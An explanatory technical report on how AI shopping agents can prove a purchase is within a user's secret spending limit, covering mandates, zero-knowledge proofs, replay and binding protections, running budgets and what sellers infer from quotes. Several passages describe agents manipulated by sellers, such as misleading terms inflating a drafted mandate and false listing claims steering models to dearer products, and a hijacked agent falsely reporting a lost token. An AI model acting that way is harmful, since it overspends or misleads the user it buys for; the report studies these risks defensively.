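The agent would first make a "Prepare" proof about the mandate. This proof doesn't depend on what a seller will ask. After getting a quote, the agent would make a "Show" proof that answered the seller's challenge and compared the limit with the price. Both proofs refer to the same committed values, so the agent can't prepare one mandate and show the limit from another.

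However, the software can't use AP2's sample mandate as it stands. OpenAC requires the holder's public key to be in the signed part of the token, but AP2 puts the agent's key in the large disclosure. OpenAC is also built for disclosures that contain a salt, a name and a value, while AP2's large disclosure contains a salt and then almost the whole mandate, with the limit nested several levels down. Someone would have to rearrange the mandate or write new circuits. Several sections of the OpenAC (2026) implementation profile were also still outlines in May 2026.

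### Preparing for an unknown price

A wallet can prepare an age check more easily than a spending-limit check because the age threshold is known in advance. If a driving licence has a signed over-18 field, the wallet doesn't have to compare numbers. It could compute most of the proof overnight and add only the response to a website's challenge the next day.

The agent doesn't know the price until a seller quotes one. The price therefore has to be a public input to the circuit, not a fixed part of it. Otherwise, shoes at $199 and shoes at $198 would need different circuits, and with Groth16 each circuit would need its own trusted setup. If p is an input, one circuit works for every price, and the agent can still do much of the work in advance:

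| Work | When it can be done |
|---|---|
| Designing the circuit and running any trusted setup | Once for each mandate format |
| Proving the signer's signature, the hashes, the decoding and the limit's position | As soon as the user has signed the mandate |
| Comparing the limit with p | After each quote |
| Proving possession of the agent's key and checking the expiry | After each challenge from a seller |
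| Disguising the prepared proof | Before each presentation |

Crescent and OpenAC separate the work on the mandate from the work on the quote. If the seller lowers the price to $189, the agent can reuse the mandate part and redo only the quote part. With Longfellow, the agent has to redo the whole proof.

How much this saves depends on the number of proofs per mandate. AP2 allows a mandate that the agent can use once a month for a year, and one preparation could serve all 12 purchases. The sneaker mandate lasts an hour and covers one pair of shoes. If the agent finds them at the first shop, preparation only moves computation from the checkout to the search. With Vega, that saves the user less than a tenth of a second. The agent needs to start preparing at least 20 seconds before it expects to buy if it uses Crescent.

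## One complete purchase, and what its proof leaves unproved

The proof that a purchase is within the spending limit is one message in a longer exchange between the agent, the seller and whoever moves the money. The other messages determine which order the proof applies to and whether anyone can reuse it.

### Seven messages

Suppose the sneaker seller itself checks the limit and the mandate has a BBS signature. With an ordinary signature, only the form of the proof in message 4 would change.

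1. *The mandate, from the signer to the agent.* The trusted surface shows the user a limit of $200. Once the user approves, the signer signs L = 20000, the currency, an expiry time and the agent's blinded key. Without this signature, the agent could invent a limit.
2. *The request, from the agent to the seller.* The agent asks for the shoes in the user's size and gives a delivery address. It leaves out the limit, because a request for shoes "under $200" would tell the seller what the proof is supposed to hide.
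3. *The offer, from the seller to the agent.* The seller signs the order details, the price of 19900 US cents, its own name, an expiry time and a *nonce*, a random number that it uses only once. The price has to include tax and delivery. If the seller added $12 for delivery after the check, the user would pay $211. Without the seller's signature, the agent could not show later that the seller had agreed to $199.
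4. *The proof, from the agent to the seller.* The agent sends 1,280 bytes that prove its signed limit is at least 19900. Otherwise the seller would have to see L or take the agent's word for it.
5. *The acceptance, from the seller to the agent.* The seller checks the proof against its own copy of the offer and marks the nonce as used. If it relied on details that the agent sent back, a hijacked agent could order the $199 shoes with a proof for a $19 pair.
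6. *The payment authorisation, from the agent to the payment service.* The agent signs an instruction to pay this seller exactly 19900 cents for this order. If the proof alone were enough to collect the money, a seller could charge for an order that the agent had decided not to place.
7. *The receipt, from the payment service to the agent and the seller.* The seller ships the shoes once it knows that the payment succeeded. Without a receipt, an agent that lost its connection might buy a second pair.

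AP2 already has counterparts for most of these messages. The seller's signed offer, for example, goes into the closed checkout mandate. UCP's *AP2 Mandates* (2026) requires that mandate to contain the seller's signature as well as the terms. The signature from the agent's side therefore covers the seller's signature, so neither side can swap in a different offer later.

If the payment processor checks the limit instead, the seller forwards the offer and the proof. The processor must then compare the price in the offer with the amount the seller asks it to collect. Otherwise, the seller could obtain a proof for $199 and submit a charge for $250.

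### Binding the proof to one order

The agent ties the proof to an order by including the order's details in the hash that produces its Fiat–Shamir challenge. The seller repeats the calculation with the details in its own records. If any detail differs, the seller gets a different challenge and the agent's responses fail verification.

The toy Schnorr proof for y = 8 shows the effect. The agent's first message was 18, the challenge was 4 and the reply was 7, so both sides of the check came to 13. If someone attaches this proof to another order, the hash gives a different challenge, say 9. The left side is still 2^7, which leaves a remainder of 13, but the right side is now 18 × 8^9, which leaves a remainder of 1, so the check fails.

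The hash needs seven details:

| Detail | What could happen without it |
|---|---|
| Order reference | The proof for the sneakers also passes for another order at the same price |
| Price | A processor receives the proof with a charge for $250 |
| Currency | A proof about 19,900 yen passes for 19,900 US cents, which are worth more |
| Seller | A dishonest shop passes the proof to another shop and orders goods there |
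| Agent's key | A thief with a stolen card attaches the proof to an order signed with the thief's own key |
| Nonce | Someone submits the proof twice, and the seller ships two pairs |
| Expiry | Someone keeps the proof and uses it next week, after the user has changed plans |

Some of these protections overlap. If the order reference is a hash of the whole signed offer, as in AP2, it also fixes the price, the currency and the seller. An order number does not, because a shop can change the price of an order and keep its number. The range proof also checks the price, because the seller uses the price p to calculate D = C − p·G.

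The proof needs to name the seller even if it includes a nonce. A dishonest shop could open an order at a second shop, receive that shop's nonce and give it to the agent as its own. The second shop would then get a proof with the right nonce, and could detect the trick only if the proof named the shop the agent thought it was dealing with.

The agent can create a new key pair for each order, include the new public key in the hash and sign the order with the matching private key, so that shops can't recognise the agent by its public key.

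*Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) tested two of these protections in simulations at eBay. One check compared a hash of the task, agent, merchant and permitted action with the hash in the mandate. The other accepted each nonce only once. Each stopped attacks that the other missed. The nonce check misses a valid mandate sent to the wrong merchant if its nonce is unused, and the hash check misses a mandate submitted twice to the right merchant because the hash matches both times. A verifier with neither check stopped none of the attacks in the test, and one with both stopped them all.

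The verifier has to look up the nonce and mark it as used in a single step, or two copies that arrive at the same moment could both pass. It can delete a nonce when the offer expires, so the memory it needs depends on current traffic, not the number of past sales. At 10,000 purchases a second and a five-minute expiry, it would store about three million nonces. Lan and colleagues measured an average delay of 3.8 milliseconds at that rate, without zero-knowledge proofs. Their baseline reflects AP2 as it stood in February 2026. *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandh and colleagues, 2026) reports that AP2 version 0.2 added defences against replay in April.

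### Binding the payment to the same order

A well-bound proof is of limited use if the payment can count towards a different order. *Signed but Unbound* (You, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) examines this problem for USDC payments. The payer's wallet signs the amount, the recipient, a validity period and a nonce, but no order details. Wallets normally choose the nonce at random.

The researchers ran local copies of the deployed payment code with 300 randomly generated mandates. When the nonce was random, every attempt to pass off a payment as one for another order at the same price succeeded. When the nonce was a hash of the mandate's terms, every attempt failed. Switching to the hash needs no new token software. An agent buying the sneakers could use the hash of the signed offer in both the challenge for its proof and the nonce for its payment.

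Payments with identical terms are common. In a sample from the Base network, You and colleagues found that 40.1% of authorisations overlapped with another for the same payer, recipient and amount. A seller can tell such payments apart if it records which nonce belongs to which order, but not if it checks only the recipient and the amount.

The signature also does not always restrict who can submit the payment. Of 26,653 sampled payments, 98.7% used a method that lets anyone with a copy of the signature submit the payment. An outsider cannot redirect the money this way, but can submit the payment before the seller's payment service does. The service's attempt then fails, and the seller may think the customer has not paid.

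### A working system with a public cap

Gopalakrishna's trading system, in which an agent proves that a secret order is below a public cap, implements much of this exchange. A small program called a gateway issues the nonce and checks the proof. It contains no language model, so no prompt can make it accept a bad proof. The company's compliance team signs each rule, because a hijacked agent that could write its own rules would register a higher cap.

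The system works with two common protocols: MCP, which connects AI models to tools, and Agent2Agent, which carries messages between agents. Neither has a place for a proof, so Gopalakrishna defines an attachment that fits into both. The gateway refuses any order that needs a proof and arrives without one. In a test with five orders over MCP, the gateway accepted the compliant order and rejected one without a proof, one with an altered proof, one with a proof taken from a different order and one above the cap. In separate tests, it also rejected proofs made for an old nonce or an earlier version of the rule.

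Gopalakrishna built the proofs in two ways. With the bit-by-bit method, the whole exchange takes a median of 1.51 seconds. With Bulletproofs, Gopalakrishna estimates about 7 milliseconds plus the time for sending and storing data. That estimate covers only one 32-bit range, and a secret order needs two. One joint proof for both would be 672 bytes and, judging by the paper's 64-bit measurements, would take about 11.5 milliseconds to create. Combining more ranges saves more space. A joint proof for sixteen 64-bit ranges is 928 bytes, compared with 10,752 bytes for separate proofs, but takes about 173 milliseconds to create.

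When the cap is the secret, as in the sneaker purchase, one range proof is enough, but the agent must also prove that someone signed the cap. The trading agent doesn't need this second proof because the gateway reads the cap from a signed public rule. With a secret cap, the compliance team can publish only the rule that the price must not exceed the signed cap, along with a list of signers it trusts. A gateway that cannot read the cap cannot detect that one customer's cap is suspiciously high, so the signer has to catch such errors.

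### Hiding the price too

Acharya proposes to make these checks on a blockchain. A smart contract, which is a program that runs on the blockchain, holds the user's money and pays only if the agent shows that the user allowed the purchase.

In two of Acharya's three designs, the seller could find out the limit. The contract either reads a signed mandate, such as one for up to three items at $100 each, or applies a rule stored in its own code. On a public blockchain, anyone can read both. Only the third design, which uses a zero-knowledge proof, can keep the limit secret. Acharya states what this proof should establish but does not specify a circuit or signature scheme, so nobody can yet measure its size or speed.

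Acharya also wants the proof to hide the price, but the seller already knows it. The public would learn it too if the agent paid with an ordinary stablecoin, because the blockchain would show the $199 transfer. In Acharya's own example, observers see that an agent paid $50 to a named service.

Hiding the price makes sense only if the payment system hides amounts from the public. The agent could then commit to the price as P = p·G + s·H and tell the seller s, so the seller could check that P commits to 19900. The contract would calculate C − P, and the agent would supply the two range proofs that a hidden amount needs. The payment would have to use the same P, because otherwise a hijacked agent could prove that $199 is within the limit and then send $900 to an accomplice.

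*Device-Native Autonomous Agents for Privacy-Preserving Negotiations* (Roy and Singh, 2026) applies a similar proof to bargaining. With each offer, an agent sends a Groth16 proof that the price lies between a secret minimum and maximum. The proof takes 80 milliseconds to create on a high-end device. But the circuit they describe doesn't check that a user signed the range, so an agent could pick a range to fit the price. Roy and Singh rely on secure hardware to show that each agent is running approved software, and this step adds 45 milliseconds per session.

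### The source-integrity gap

Gopalakrishna calls this weakness the source-integrity gap. A trading agent with an order for $12.5 million could commit to $7.35 million instead, and its proof would still be valid.

Gopalakrishna solves this by reading the order and creating the commitment inside an *enclave*, an isolated area of a processor. The hardware produces an *attestation*, a signed statement that identifies the software in the enclave by its hash. If the attestation and the proof were independent, the agent could combine an attestation from one order with a proof from another. Gopalakrishna therefore links them to each other. The attestation contains a hash of the commitment, the rule, the nonce and the order, and the challenge for the proof includes a hash of the attestation.

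The tests used a mock attestation authority whose secret key anyone can derive, so they show that the software rejects mismatched documents, but not that it would withstand an attacker. On real hardware, the attestation would be several kilobytes, much larger than the 608-byte proof, and every software update would need a newly approved hash. An enclave also cannot detect a false order supplied by its host computer, so it needs an encrypted connection directly to the official record.

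A proof that covers the signature on the spending limit L shows, without an enclave, that L is the number the signer signed. If that number was already wrong when it was signed, the proof still uses the wrong limit.

### A limit the user did not intend

Aviv and colleagues show how this can happen. A user wants a camera for at most $50. Misleading product terms lead the agent to draft a mandate with a maximum of $80, supposedly to leave some room at checkout. The user approves it, and the seller charges $80. All the signatures are valid, and a zero-knowledge proof that the price is within the mandate's limit would be too.

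The researchers list 48 threats to AP2 and rate eight of them as high-risk. They built their own test system because no complete public deployment of AP2 was available, so their work shows that the attacks are possible but not how often they would succeed in practice. To prevent the camera attack, they recommend that the trusted surface display the exact maximum and reject it if it is above the user's limit. The surface needs to get that limit directly from the user, not from the agent's draft.

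Users may misunderstand a correct number on the screen. Someone who approves "$200" may take it as the total for the day, when the mandate allows $200 for each purchase. Cryptographic binding can make approval screens harder to read. You et al. tested payments in the MetaMask wallet that passed through a separate contract. The wallet showed the contract's address instead of the merchant's, and the order appeared only as part of a long nonce. When they changed the order, the amount and the recipient on the screen stayed the same.

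### Money and payment

Proving that a purchase is within a signed limit doesn't show that the user's account can cover it. A user with $250 could give two agents a limit of $200 each. Each agent could truthfully prove that a $199 purchase is within its limit, but the account could cover only one. The bank may also have blocked the card since the user signed the mandate. The seller therefore has to wait for the payment to succeed before shipping the shoes.

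### A poor choice within the limit

Signed mandates are strong evidence of the facts they contain. However, *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026), a study of how ready merchants' websites are for AI agents, points out that the mandates do not show that the cart matched what the person asked for.

*Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (Louck, Dvir and Stulman, 2026) measured how easily a seller can influence that choice by adding false factual claims to product listings, such as that the cheaper of two suitable products was no longer available. Given such claims, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite recommended the more expensive product in 73.3% of tests, compared with 41.1% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 1.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. Across 17 Google models, the rate ranged from 23.3% to 73.3%, and the larger models were not reliably better at resisting.

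The researchers also built checks that compare the signed cart with the seller's listing. These caught carts with altered prices or extra items, but accepted all 68 carts in which a false claim had changed the agent's choice, because each contained a real product at its listed price.

A spending limit helps if it is close to the price of the product the user wants. In tests on results from 27 models, a maximum equal to that price blocked all 567 purchases of a more expensive product and all 534 inflated prices. It missed all 597 unrequested extras, because they did not change the total. If the user would have been happy with a $120 pair of shoes, a $200 limit lets a persuasive seller charge up to $80 more. Hiding the limit keeps the seller from knowing that margin, but the seller can still try to sell a $199 pair.

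Louck and colleagues suggest asking the user to confirm when an agent chooses something more expensive than the cheapest suitable product. This rule flagged all 68 manipulated carts, but it also interrupted all 16 legitimate purchases of a more expensive product for which the user had given no budget. It does not interrupt purchases within a stated budget, because the budget counts as permission to spend that much. A signed limit of $200 would therefore prevent the warning for the $199 sneakers. A user who already knows which shoes they want can get better protection by naming them in the checkout mandate, where the seller has to check the items as well as the shop.

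## Budgets that run down over several purchases

A proof about one purchase cannot enforce a total over several. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Proposes Intent Layer for Agentic Card Payments* gives the example of a consumer who lets an agent spend up to $300 a month on groceries, starting with a purchase of $70. Suppose the next two purchases cost $95 and $60. The agent has now spent $225 and has $75 left, but it tries to buy a basket for $80. A verifier that compares $80 with the signed $300 limit will accept the purchase. So will a verifier that checks a range proof, because the limit minus the price, 30000 − 8000 in cents, is not negative.

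The mandate is the same at the fourth purchase as at the first, so it cannot show what the agent has spent since the user signed it. Asking the agent for its earlier receipts would not help, because it could leave one out. Without the $60 receipt, the other two and the new basket would add up to only $245. Someone other than the agent has to keep a record that changes with each purchase.

The user could instead allow four purchases of at most $75 each, so that the total could never exceed $300. But that would have ruled out the $95 purchase, and a verifier would still have to count the purchases.

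### AP2's running total

AP2 has a budget condition for mandates that an agent may use repeatedly. The new payment plus the amounts in all earlier closed payment mandates must not exceed the maximum, and the verifier must add each payment it approves to the total. The $80 basket fails this test because 225 + 80 = 305.

AP2 does not specify a single party to keep the total. The credential provider and, where it takes part, the network must both check every payment condition, so each needs the full spending history. One of AP2's examples lets the agent choose between a card and a bank account. If different providers hold these, each sees only some of the spending, and the agent could spend $300 through each.

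Mismatched units can also cause mistakes. AP2's example writes a $1,000 budget as 1000.00, but payment amounts are in cents. A verifier that doesn't convert would reject the first $70 purchase from the $300 budget, because 7000 is more than 300. If the signer instead wrote that budget in cents, as 30000, a verifier could read it as $30,000.

The budget also does not reset each month. AP2's "monthly" setting spaces purchases a month apart, so it would allow only one grocery order a month. To place several orders a month, the user would need a separate mandate for each month. AP2 can restrict a payment to a range of dates, so the user could sign twelve mandates in advance.

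Overlapping orders are another risk. If two $50 orders arrive together when $75 is left, a careless verifier could check each against the old total of $225 and approve both, bringing the total to $325. Under AP2, the agent is not supposed to present an open mandate again until it has a receipt showing that the previous attempt failed. Taken literally, this rule would end the grocery mandate after its first successful purchase, because a successful purchase produces no failure receipt.

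The rule also depends on the agent, which AP2 treats as a potential attacker. AP2 requires all validation to run in deterministic code, which is ordinary software with no language model. If that software also holds the agent's signing key, it can refuse to sign a second order while the first is open, whatever the model outputs. This protects the user from a model that makes a mistake or is manipulated, but not from a thief who has copied the key. The credential provider must therefore keep its own running total, and check and update it in a single step.

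Receipts help keep that record correct. If the $60 order fails, the payment processor sends the credential provider a receipt with an error, and the provider can subtract the $60 from the total. The receipt identifies the closed mandate by its hash but doesn't include the amount, so the provider has to keep the mandate too. AP2's budget condition has no rule for goods the user later returns.

### Intent Services

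On 1 September, the card standards body EMVCo (2026) proposed a shared record for this purpose. Its draft framework describes "Intent Services", which would let authorised participants register what a consumer has approved, look it up and update its state before, during and after a payment.

For the groceries, a credential provider might register a $300 budget for October. Each payment would refer to this entry, and the total spent would rise to $70, $165 and then $225. When the $80 payment arrived, the shared record would show that only $75 was left, even if the earlier payments had gone through other companies. EMVCo intends the services to complement signed mandates such as Mastercard's Verifiable Intent, which prove what the user approved, by tracking how much of it the agent has used.

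The record would not automatically cover every payment, because EMVCo is focusing on cards. If the agent paid the $60 in a stablecoin, someone would have to report that payment to the service.

EMVCo promises "authorised retrieval" of this data in its announcement but does not list who could read the budget. The operator of the service would presumably need both the budget and the running total. A card issuer needs at least the result of the comparison to decide whether to approve a payment. PYMNTS includes merchants among the participants the framework should help, but a seller needs only a yes or no. If the seller could read the remaining balance, it would know that it could charge $75 for a $60 basket. It would learn more from that balance than from the original $300 in the mandate.

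The consultation closed on 30 September, and in early October PYMNTS still described the services as proposed. On 13 October, American Express published a related framework called Intent Intelligence. The customer approves a maximum budget, and the card issuer receives it before the agent buys anything, according to The Paypers' *American Express publishes Intent Intelligence framework*. One approval can cover purchases such as shoes and socks from different shops, as etailment's *American Express* (2026) explains. American Express is both a card issuer and a network, so it sees every charge to its own cards and could keep a running total without a shared service. The framework had no live integrations in October, according to ABC Money's *Amex sets out how AI shopping agents should prove what customers asked* (2026).

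### A balance that only the agent knows

A token with a hidden balance can enforce a budget without giving anyone but the agent the running total. The agent holds a token with a signed balance B and a one-time serial number. To spend an amount s:

1. The agent reveals the serial number and s, but not B.
2. It commits to the remainder, B − s, and proves that this is not negative.
3. The signer checks that it has not seen the serial number before, and records it.
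4. The signer signs the commitment, which gives the agent a new token with the balance B − s and a new serial number that the signer has not seen.

*Anonymous Credit Tokens* (Schlesinger and Katz, 2026) sets out a complete design, written for online services that sell credits or limit how many requests each user can make. *Anonymous Credit Tokens Privacy Pass Integration* (Schlesinger) reports that Google and Cloudflare were exploring the tokens as a way to limit requests from AI agents.

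The tokens use a variant of BBS signatures. For each purchase, the agent picks the next serial number k′ and a random number r′, and commits to them together with the remainder:

M = (B − s)·H₁ + k′·H₂ + r′·H₃

The agent builds M from commitments to the separate bits of B − s, with an OR-proof for each bit. It puts k′ into the commitment for the lowest bit, which has a weight of 1, so k′ appears exactly once in the weighted sum. The signer calculates the sum itself, so it knows the remainder it is signing is the one the agent proved is not negative. A shared response in the Schnorr proofs ties B to the old token, so the agent can't start from an invented balance.

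The four grocery purchases then look like this, in cents:

| Price s | Balance before | Serial number revealed | Remainder | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7000 | 30000 | First | 23000 | New token |
| 9500 | 23000 | Second | 13500 | New token |
| 6000 | 13500 | Third | 7500 | New token |
| 8000 | 7500 | Fourth | −500 | No valid proof |

The agent cannot write −500 as a sum of bits, so it cannot make the fourth proof. It cannot reuse the $300 token either, because the signer has already recorded the first serial number.

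The signer knows that it issued a $300 token to this user, and later sees a $95 payment with an unfamiliar serial number. The proof contains nothing that links the two, even for a signer with unlimited computing power. However, the signer sees every amount, and it may also recognise the user by the timing of a purchase or the agent's network address.

| Item | Size |
|---|---|
| Token | 192 bytes |
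| Spend proof for balances up to $655.35 (16 bits) | about 2.5 kB |
| Spend proof for balances up to $42.9 million (32 bits) | about 4.5 kB |
| Signer's reply | 160 bytes |
| Record of a used serial number | 32 bytes |

With 32 bits, the agent does 283 curve-point multiplications to make the proof, and the signer does 184 to check it and reply. At roughly 0.05 milliseconds each on a desktop core, this takes the agent about 14 milliseconds and the signer about 9. The check needs no pairing because the signer can use its private key.

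This also means nobody else can verify the proof. *Privacy Pass Issuance Protocol for Anonymous Credit Tokens* (Schlesinger and Meunier, 2026) therefore requires the same organisation to issue and accept the tokens. Three grocery shops could not check the agent's token themselves, so the agent would have to send each proof to the signer, perhaps its credential provider, which would then release a payment token for the exact price.

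In a working version from February 2026, Schlesinger and Katz add an option that uses a pairing curve to let anyone verify a spend proof. A shop could then confirm that the agent's token once held at least $80. But the shop would still have to contact the signer, because it would not know whether the agent had already used that token elsewhere and couldn't sign the next token.

### Simultaneous orders, returns and lost tokens

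An agent with one token can make only one purchase at a time, because it has no valid token until the signer replies. Schlesinger and Meunier treat this limit as an advantage. If a thief copies the token, only the first copy to reach the signer works. As with a nonce, the signer has to check and record the serial number in a single step.

To place simultaneous orders, the agent would need several tokens. Suppose the signer splits the $300 into three $100 tokens. After the purchases of $70, $95 and $60, they hold $30, $5 and $40, which still totals $75, but no single token can pay for a $50 basket. The agent could combine two tokens if the signer accepted two proofs for one order, but the signer would then know that both belonged to the same user.

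Groceries sold by weight may cost less than expected. The agent could reserve $65 for the third order. If the final price was $60, the signer could return $5 without knowing the balance. In the toy arithmetic with remainders after division by 23, 6 is a commitment to 2, because 2^2 × 3^5 leaves 6. The signer adds one unit by multiplying 6 by 2. This gives 12, which is a commitment to 3, because 2^3 × 3^5 leaves 12.

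However, the whole balance is unavailable while the signer waits for the final price. With $135 left and $65 reserved, the agent can't spend the other $70. If the shop sends the order in two parcels and charges for the second on Thursday, the agent may have to wait until then to buy anything else.

Returned goods are harder to handle. If the user sends back a $20 item two weeks later, the signer can't add $20 to the agent's current token because it can't tell which token that is. It could issue a separate $20 token, but that would split the budget further. It could instead credit the $20 during the next purchase, but that would link the purchase to the returned item. The agent can't collect the money by spending $0, because the design never returns more than the amount spent.

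The agent can lose its remaining budget if the connection breaks just after the signer records the serial number for the $95 purchase. The old token is then invalid, and the new one, worth $135, hasn't arrived. Schlesinger and Katz require the agent to save its secret numbers before it sends the proof, and the signer to keep its reply so the agent can ask for it again.

The signer may delete old replies after a time limit, and an agent that misses the limit needs a new token. The signer doesn't know how much was left. If it issued another $300, the agent could spend $465 that month. The user therefore has to approve a new amount and should check past spending first because a hijacked agent could falsely report a lost token.

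Monthly resets are simpler. Each token carries a visible context value, such as one for October 2026, and every new token in the chain inherits it. At the end of the month, the signer stops accepting October tokens and deletes their serial numbers, which take up about 128 MB for a million users who each make four purchases a month. Everyone's month has to start on the same date, because a personal date would make a user's purchases linkable.

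If the user returns a $20 October purchase in November, after the budget has reset, the policy has to specify which month's token to issue. An October token would be worthless, while a November token would let the agent spend $320 that month.

### When a counter is enough

The signer has to be online for every purchase, so it could track the total spent itself with an ordinary counter. The counter can reserve money for several orders at once, reduce the total when the user returns something, and survive the loss of the agent's data. It also lets the user cancel the budget immediately. If the balance is hidden, the signer cannot tell which token to block, so a stolen agent could keep spending until the end of the month unless someone blocked the payment method.

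Hiding the balance adds almost no privacy for a card payment. The credential provider knows whose card it is releasing and how much each purchase costs, so it can work out the balance by subtracting these amounts from the starting budget. If the provider instead kept a counter and answered yes or no, the seller would learn no more than if the agent used a token.

A hidden balance is more useful when the signer does not handle the payment. For example, someone with cards from two banks might use an independent budget service, which would see purchases of $70 and $95 without knowing who made them. Each bank would need the service's signed approval for that order before releasing money. The service would also need many customers, because it could identify the buyer if only one customer were active.

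It also makes sense when the seller is the signer and doesn't need a delivery address. A company that sells access to an AI model could issue $300 of prepaid credit and charge each request against it, without learning which customer made the request or how much credit was left.

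## What a seller can still infer from quotes and refusals

A range proof hides the spending limit L, but the seller still sees which prices the agent accepts and refuses. With enough of these answers, the seller can work out L. How much this matters depends on what the seller can gain from knowing it.

### What secrecy is worth

*Voluntary Disclosure and Personalized Pricing* (Ali, Lewis and Vasserman, 2019) starts from a simple market that puts a figure on this. Scaled to the price of the sneakers, the market has one shop selling one pair of shoes that cost nothing to produce. The buyer's spending limit equals what the shoes are worth to them, and is equally likely to be any amount between $0 and $200. The shop names a price, and the buyer accepts or refuses it.

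A shop that sees L charges L, so it always sells and the buyer gains nothing. A shop that can't see L has to choose one price q for everyone. It sells with probability (200 − q)/200, so its average revenue is

q × (200 − q)/200

The shop's average earnings per buyer are highest at q = 100, where it sells half the time and earns $50 on average. At $80 or $120 it would earn $48. Buyers with limits above $100 pay $50 less than their limit on average, and they make up half of all buyers, so the average gain per buyer is $25.

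| Average per buyer | Shop sees L | Shop does not see L |
|---|---|---|
| Shop's revenue | $100 | $50 |
| Buyer's gain | $0 | $25 |
| Value lost because no sale takes place | $0 | $25 |

Only buyers with limits above $100 benefit from secrecy. The others don't get the shoes, but they are no worse off, because a shop that knew their limits would have charged them their full limit.

The figures depend on the assumptions. If the shoes cost the shop $60, it would charge $130 without seeing L, and the buyer's average gain would fall to $12.25. A user's limit may also differ from what the shoes are worth to them. A user who values the shoes at $150 but signs a limit of $200 to be safe could pay $50 more than they are worth. If the same user signs a limit of $120, they gain at least $30 from buying, even if the shop can read the limit.

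Competition makes the limit less useful to a seller. If two shops sell identical shoes, one that charges $200 because it knows the buyer's limit will lose the sale to one that charges $190, and undercutting can push the price down to cost. A shop that posts the same price for everyone can't charge one buyer more, but it could post a high price and send discounts only to buyers with low limits, or recommend its $199 pair to an agent that can afford it.

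### Ten quotes

Every valid proof reveals that L is at least p, as does every purchase, even one in cash. In the example, a buyer who pays $150 shows the shop that L is between $150 and $200, and the shop's best price for that customer's next pair rises from $100 to $150. A buyer who pays $100 reveals that L is at least $100, but the shop's best price stays the same.

Proofs without purchases are more dangerous. If an agent proves its claim for any price a seller quotes, the seller can find L by repeatedly halving the range. Suppose the seller knows only that L is a whole number of dollars from 0 to 1,023. With L = $200, the search goes as follows:

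| Quote | Agent's answer | Possible limits |
|---|---|---|
| $512 | Refuses | $0–$511 |
| $256 | Refuses | $0–$255 |
| $128 | Proves | $128–$255 |
| $192 | Proves | $192–$255 |
| $224 | Refuses | $192–$223 |
| $208 | Refuses | $192–$207 |
| $200 | Proves | $200–$207 |
| $204 | Refuses | $200–$203 |
| $202 | Refuses | $200–$201 |
| $201 | Refuses | $200 |

Ten yes-or-no answers can distinguish 2^10 = 1,024 possibilities, and seven more would let the seller determine the limit to the cent. All three proofs in the table are perfectly zero-knowledge, but the seller can still narrow down the limit because it chose the statements to be proved.

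### Restricting the answers

The agent can wait to prove that the price is within its limit until it has accepted a signed offer. By then, the agent has decided to buy at the quoted price and the seller has committed to selling at it. In the table, the search would end at the third quote with a sale at $128. The drawback is that the seller may have to reserve stock for an agent that turns out to have no valid mandate.

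A seller can still start at a high price, for example $300, and lower it in steps of $10 until the agent accepts at $200. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) describes this kind of bargaining as a form of price discrimination. Its most successful sellers opened far above cost and conceded gradually over several rounds, while buyers revealed what they would pay by conceding quickly. An agent that leaves after two high quotes makes this tactic risky for the seller, but may miss a good third offer.

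The agent can limit each seller to one proof, which also protects against a seller that receives a proof, claims that the order failed and quotes a higher price. The agent can safely make an exception for lower prices, because anyone who knows that L is at least $199 also knows that it is at least $189. But if the seller finds a genuine extra delivery charge of $12, the agent has to shop elsewhere. One owner with ten shop names could also collect ten answers and combine them if a delivery address or a linkable presentation shows that they come from the same user.

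An agent can reveal less about its limit by sometimes refusing for unrelated reasons. Suppose it randomly turns down one in five offers it could accept. In the $0–$200 example, a refusal at $100 would leave a one-in-six chance that the limit is $100 or more. The buyer's average gain would fall from $25 to $20 because a fifth of the purchases wouldn't happen. The protection weakens with repeated offers if the agent makes a new random choice each time. Three refusals in a row at $100 would leave less than a 1% chance that it could have paid.

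A fixed target works better. The agent might see similar shoes elsewhere for $150 and refuse anything above that. A seller that searches for the limit then finds $150 instead of $200. But the user also misses a $180 pair they would have been happy to buy.

The agent can send the proof to the credential provider instead of the seller. If the provider checks the limit, the seller learns only that the payment succeeded, which it would learn anyway. The provider has to be online and sees the price. It must also answer only the agent, and only about signed offers, or a seller could search for the limit by asking the provider about different prices.

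### Counteroffers

An agent that bargains reveals more to the seller, because its offers can depend on the limit. Rani (2026), in *Behavioral Privacy Leakage in Agentic Negotiation*, gives the example of Alice, whose agent is buying health insurance with a secret limit of $3,000. A zero-knowledge proof hides the limit, but the agent offers $2,600, then $2,850, then $2,950, and the insurer can infer from the shrinking increases that the limit is probably close to $3,000.

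Rani simulated 3,000 negotiations with limits between $2,000 and $8,000 and trained three kinds of model to estimate the limit from the offers and their timing. Between 82% and 83% of the estimates were within the permitted error of 5% on Rani's normalised scale, compared with about 10% for always guessing the middle value. However, the simulated agent's limit was unusually easy to estimate, because its offers followed a formula that moved steadily towards the limit and would reach it in the last round.

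Adding random amounts to the offers cut the accuracy to between 33% and 40%. These figures are for models trained on the old, predictable offers, so a seller that retrained on the new ones might do better. The share of negotiations that succeeded fell from 97.0% to 90.4%, and reaching agreement took 1.43 times as long. Rani reports the rise in the randomised agent's "Nash surplus" from 0.890 to 0.908 as a slight improvement, but defines this measure as the final price divided by the limit, so an increase means a buyer pays more.

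The random amounts shrink towards zero as the negotiation continues, so the last offers are close to the limit. Offers that approach a separate target would avoid this. *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026) uses a similar idea for opening offers. Its three buyers all open at 25% to 30% of the list price, although their limits range from 40% to 115% of it. The seller can't identify the richest buyer from these openings and has to probe for the limits in conversation.

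### When silence gives the limit away

The same software that proves "my limit is at least $199" can prove "my limit is at least $500". A seller could demand the second proof before showing its best products and treat any agent that doesn't provide it as having a low limit.

Suppose ten buyers have limits of $100, $200 and so on up to $1,000, and a shop with a few rare pairs serves the buyers with the highest limits first. If nobody proves a limit, the shop assumes everyone has the average, $550, so the buyer with $1,000 gains by proving it. The average of the silent buyers is now $500, so the buyer with $900 gains by proving that, which lowers the average to $450. This continues until only the buyer with $100 is silent, and the shop can then infer that limit too, even though no buyer was required to disclose anything. Economists call this process *unravelling*, and Ali and colleagues trace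 it to papers by Grossman and Milgrom in 1981.

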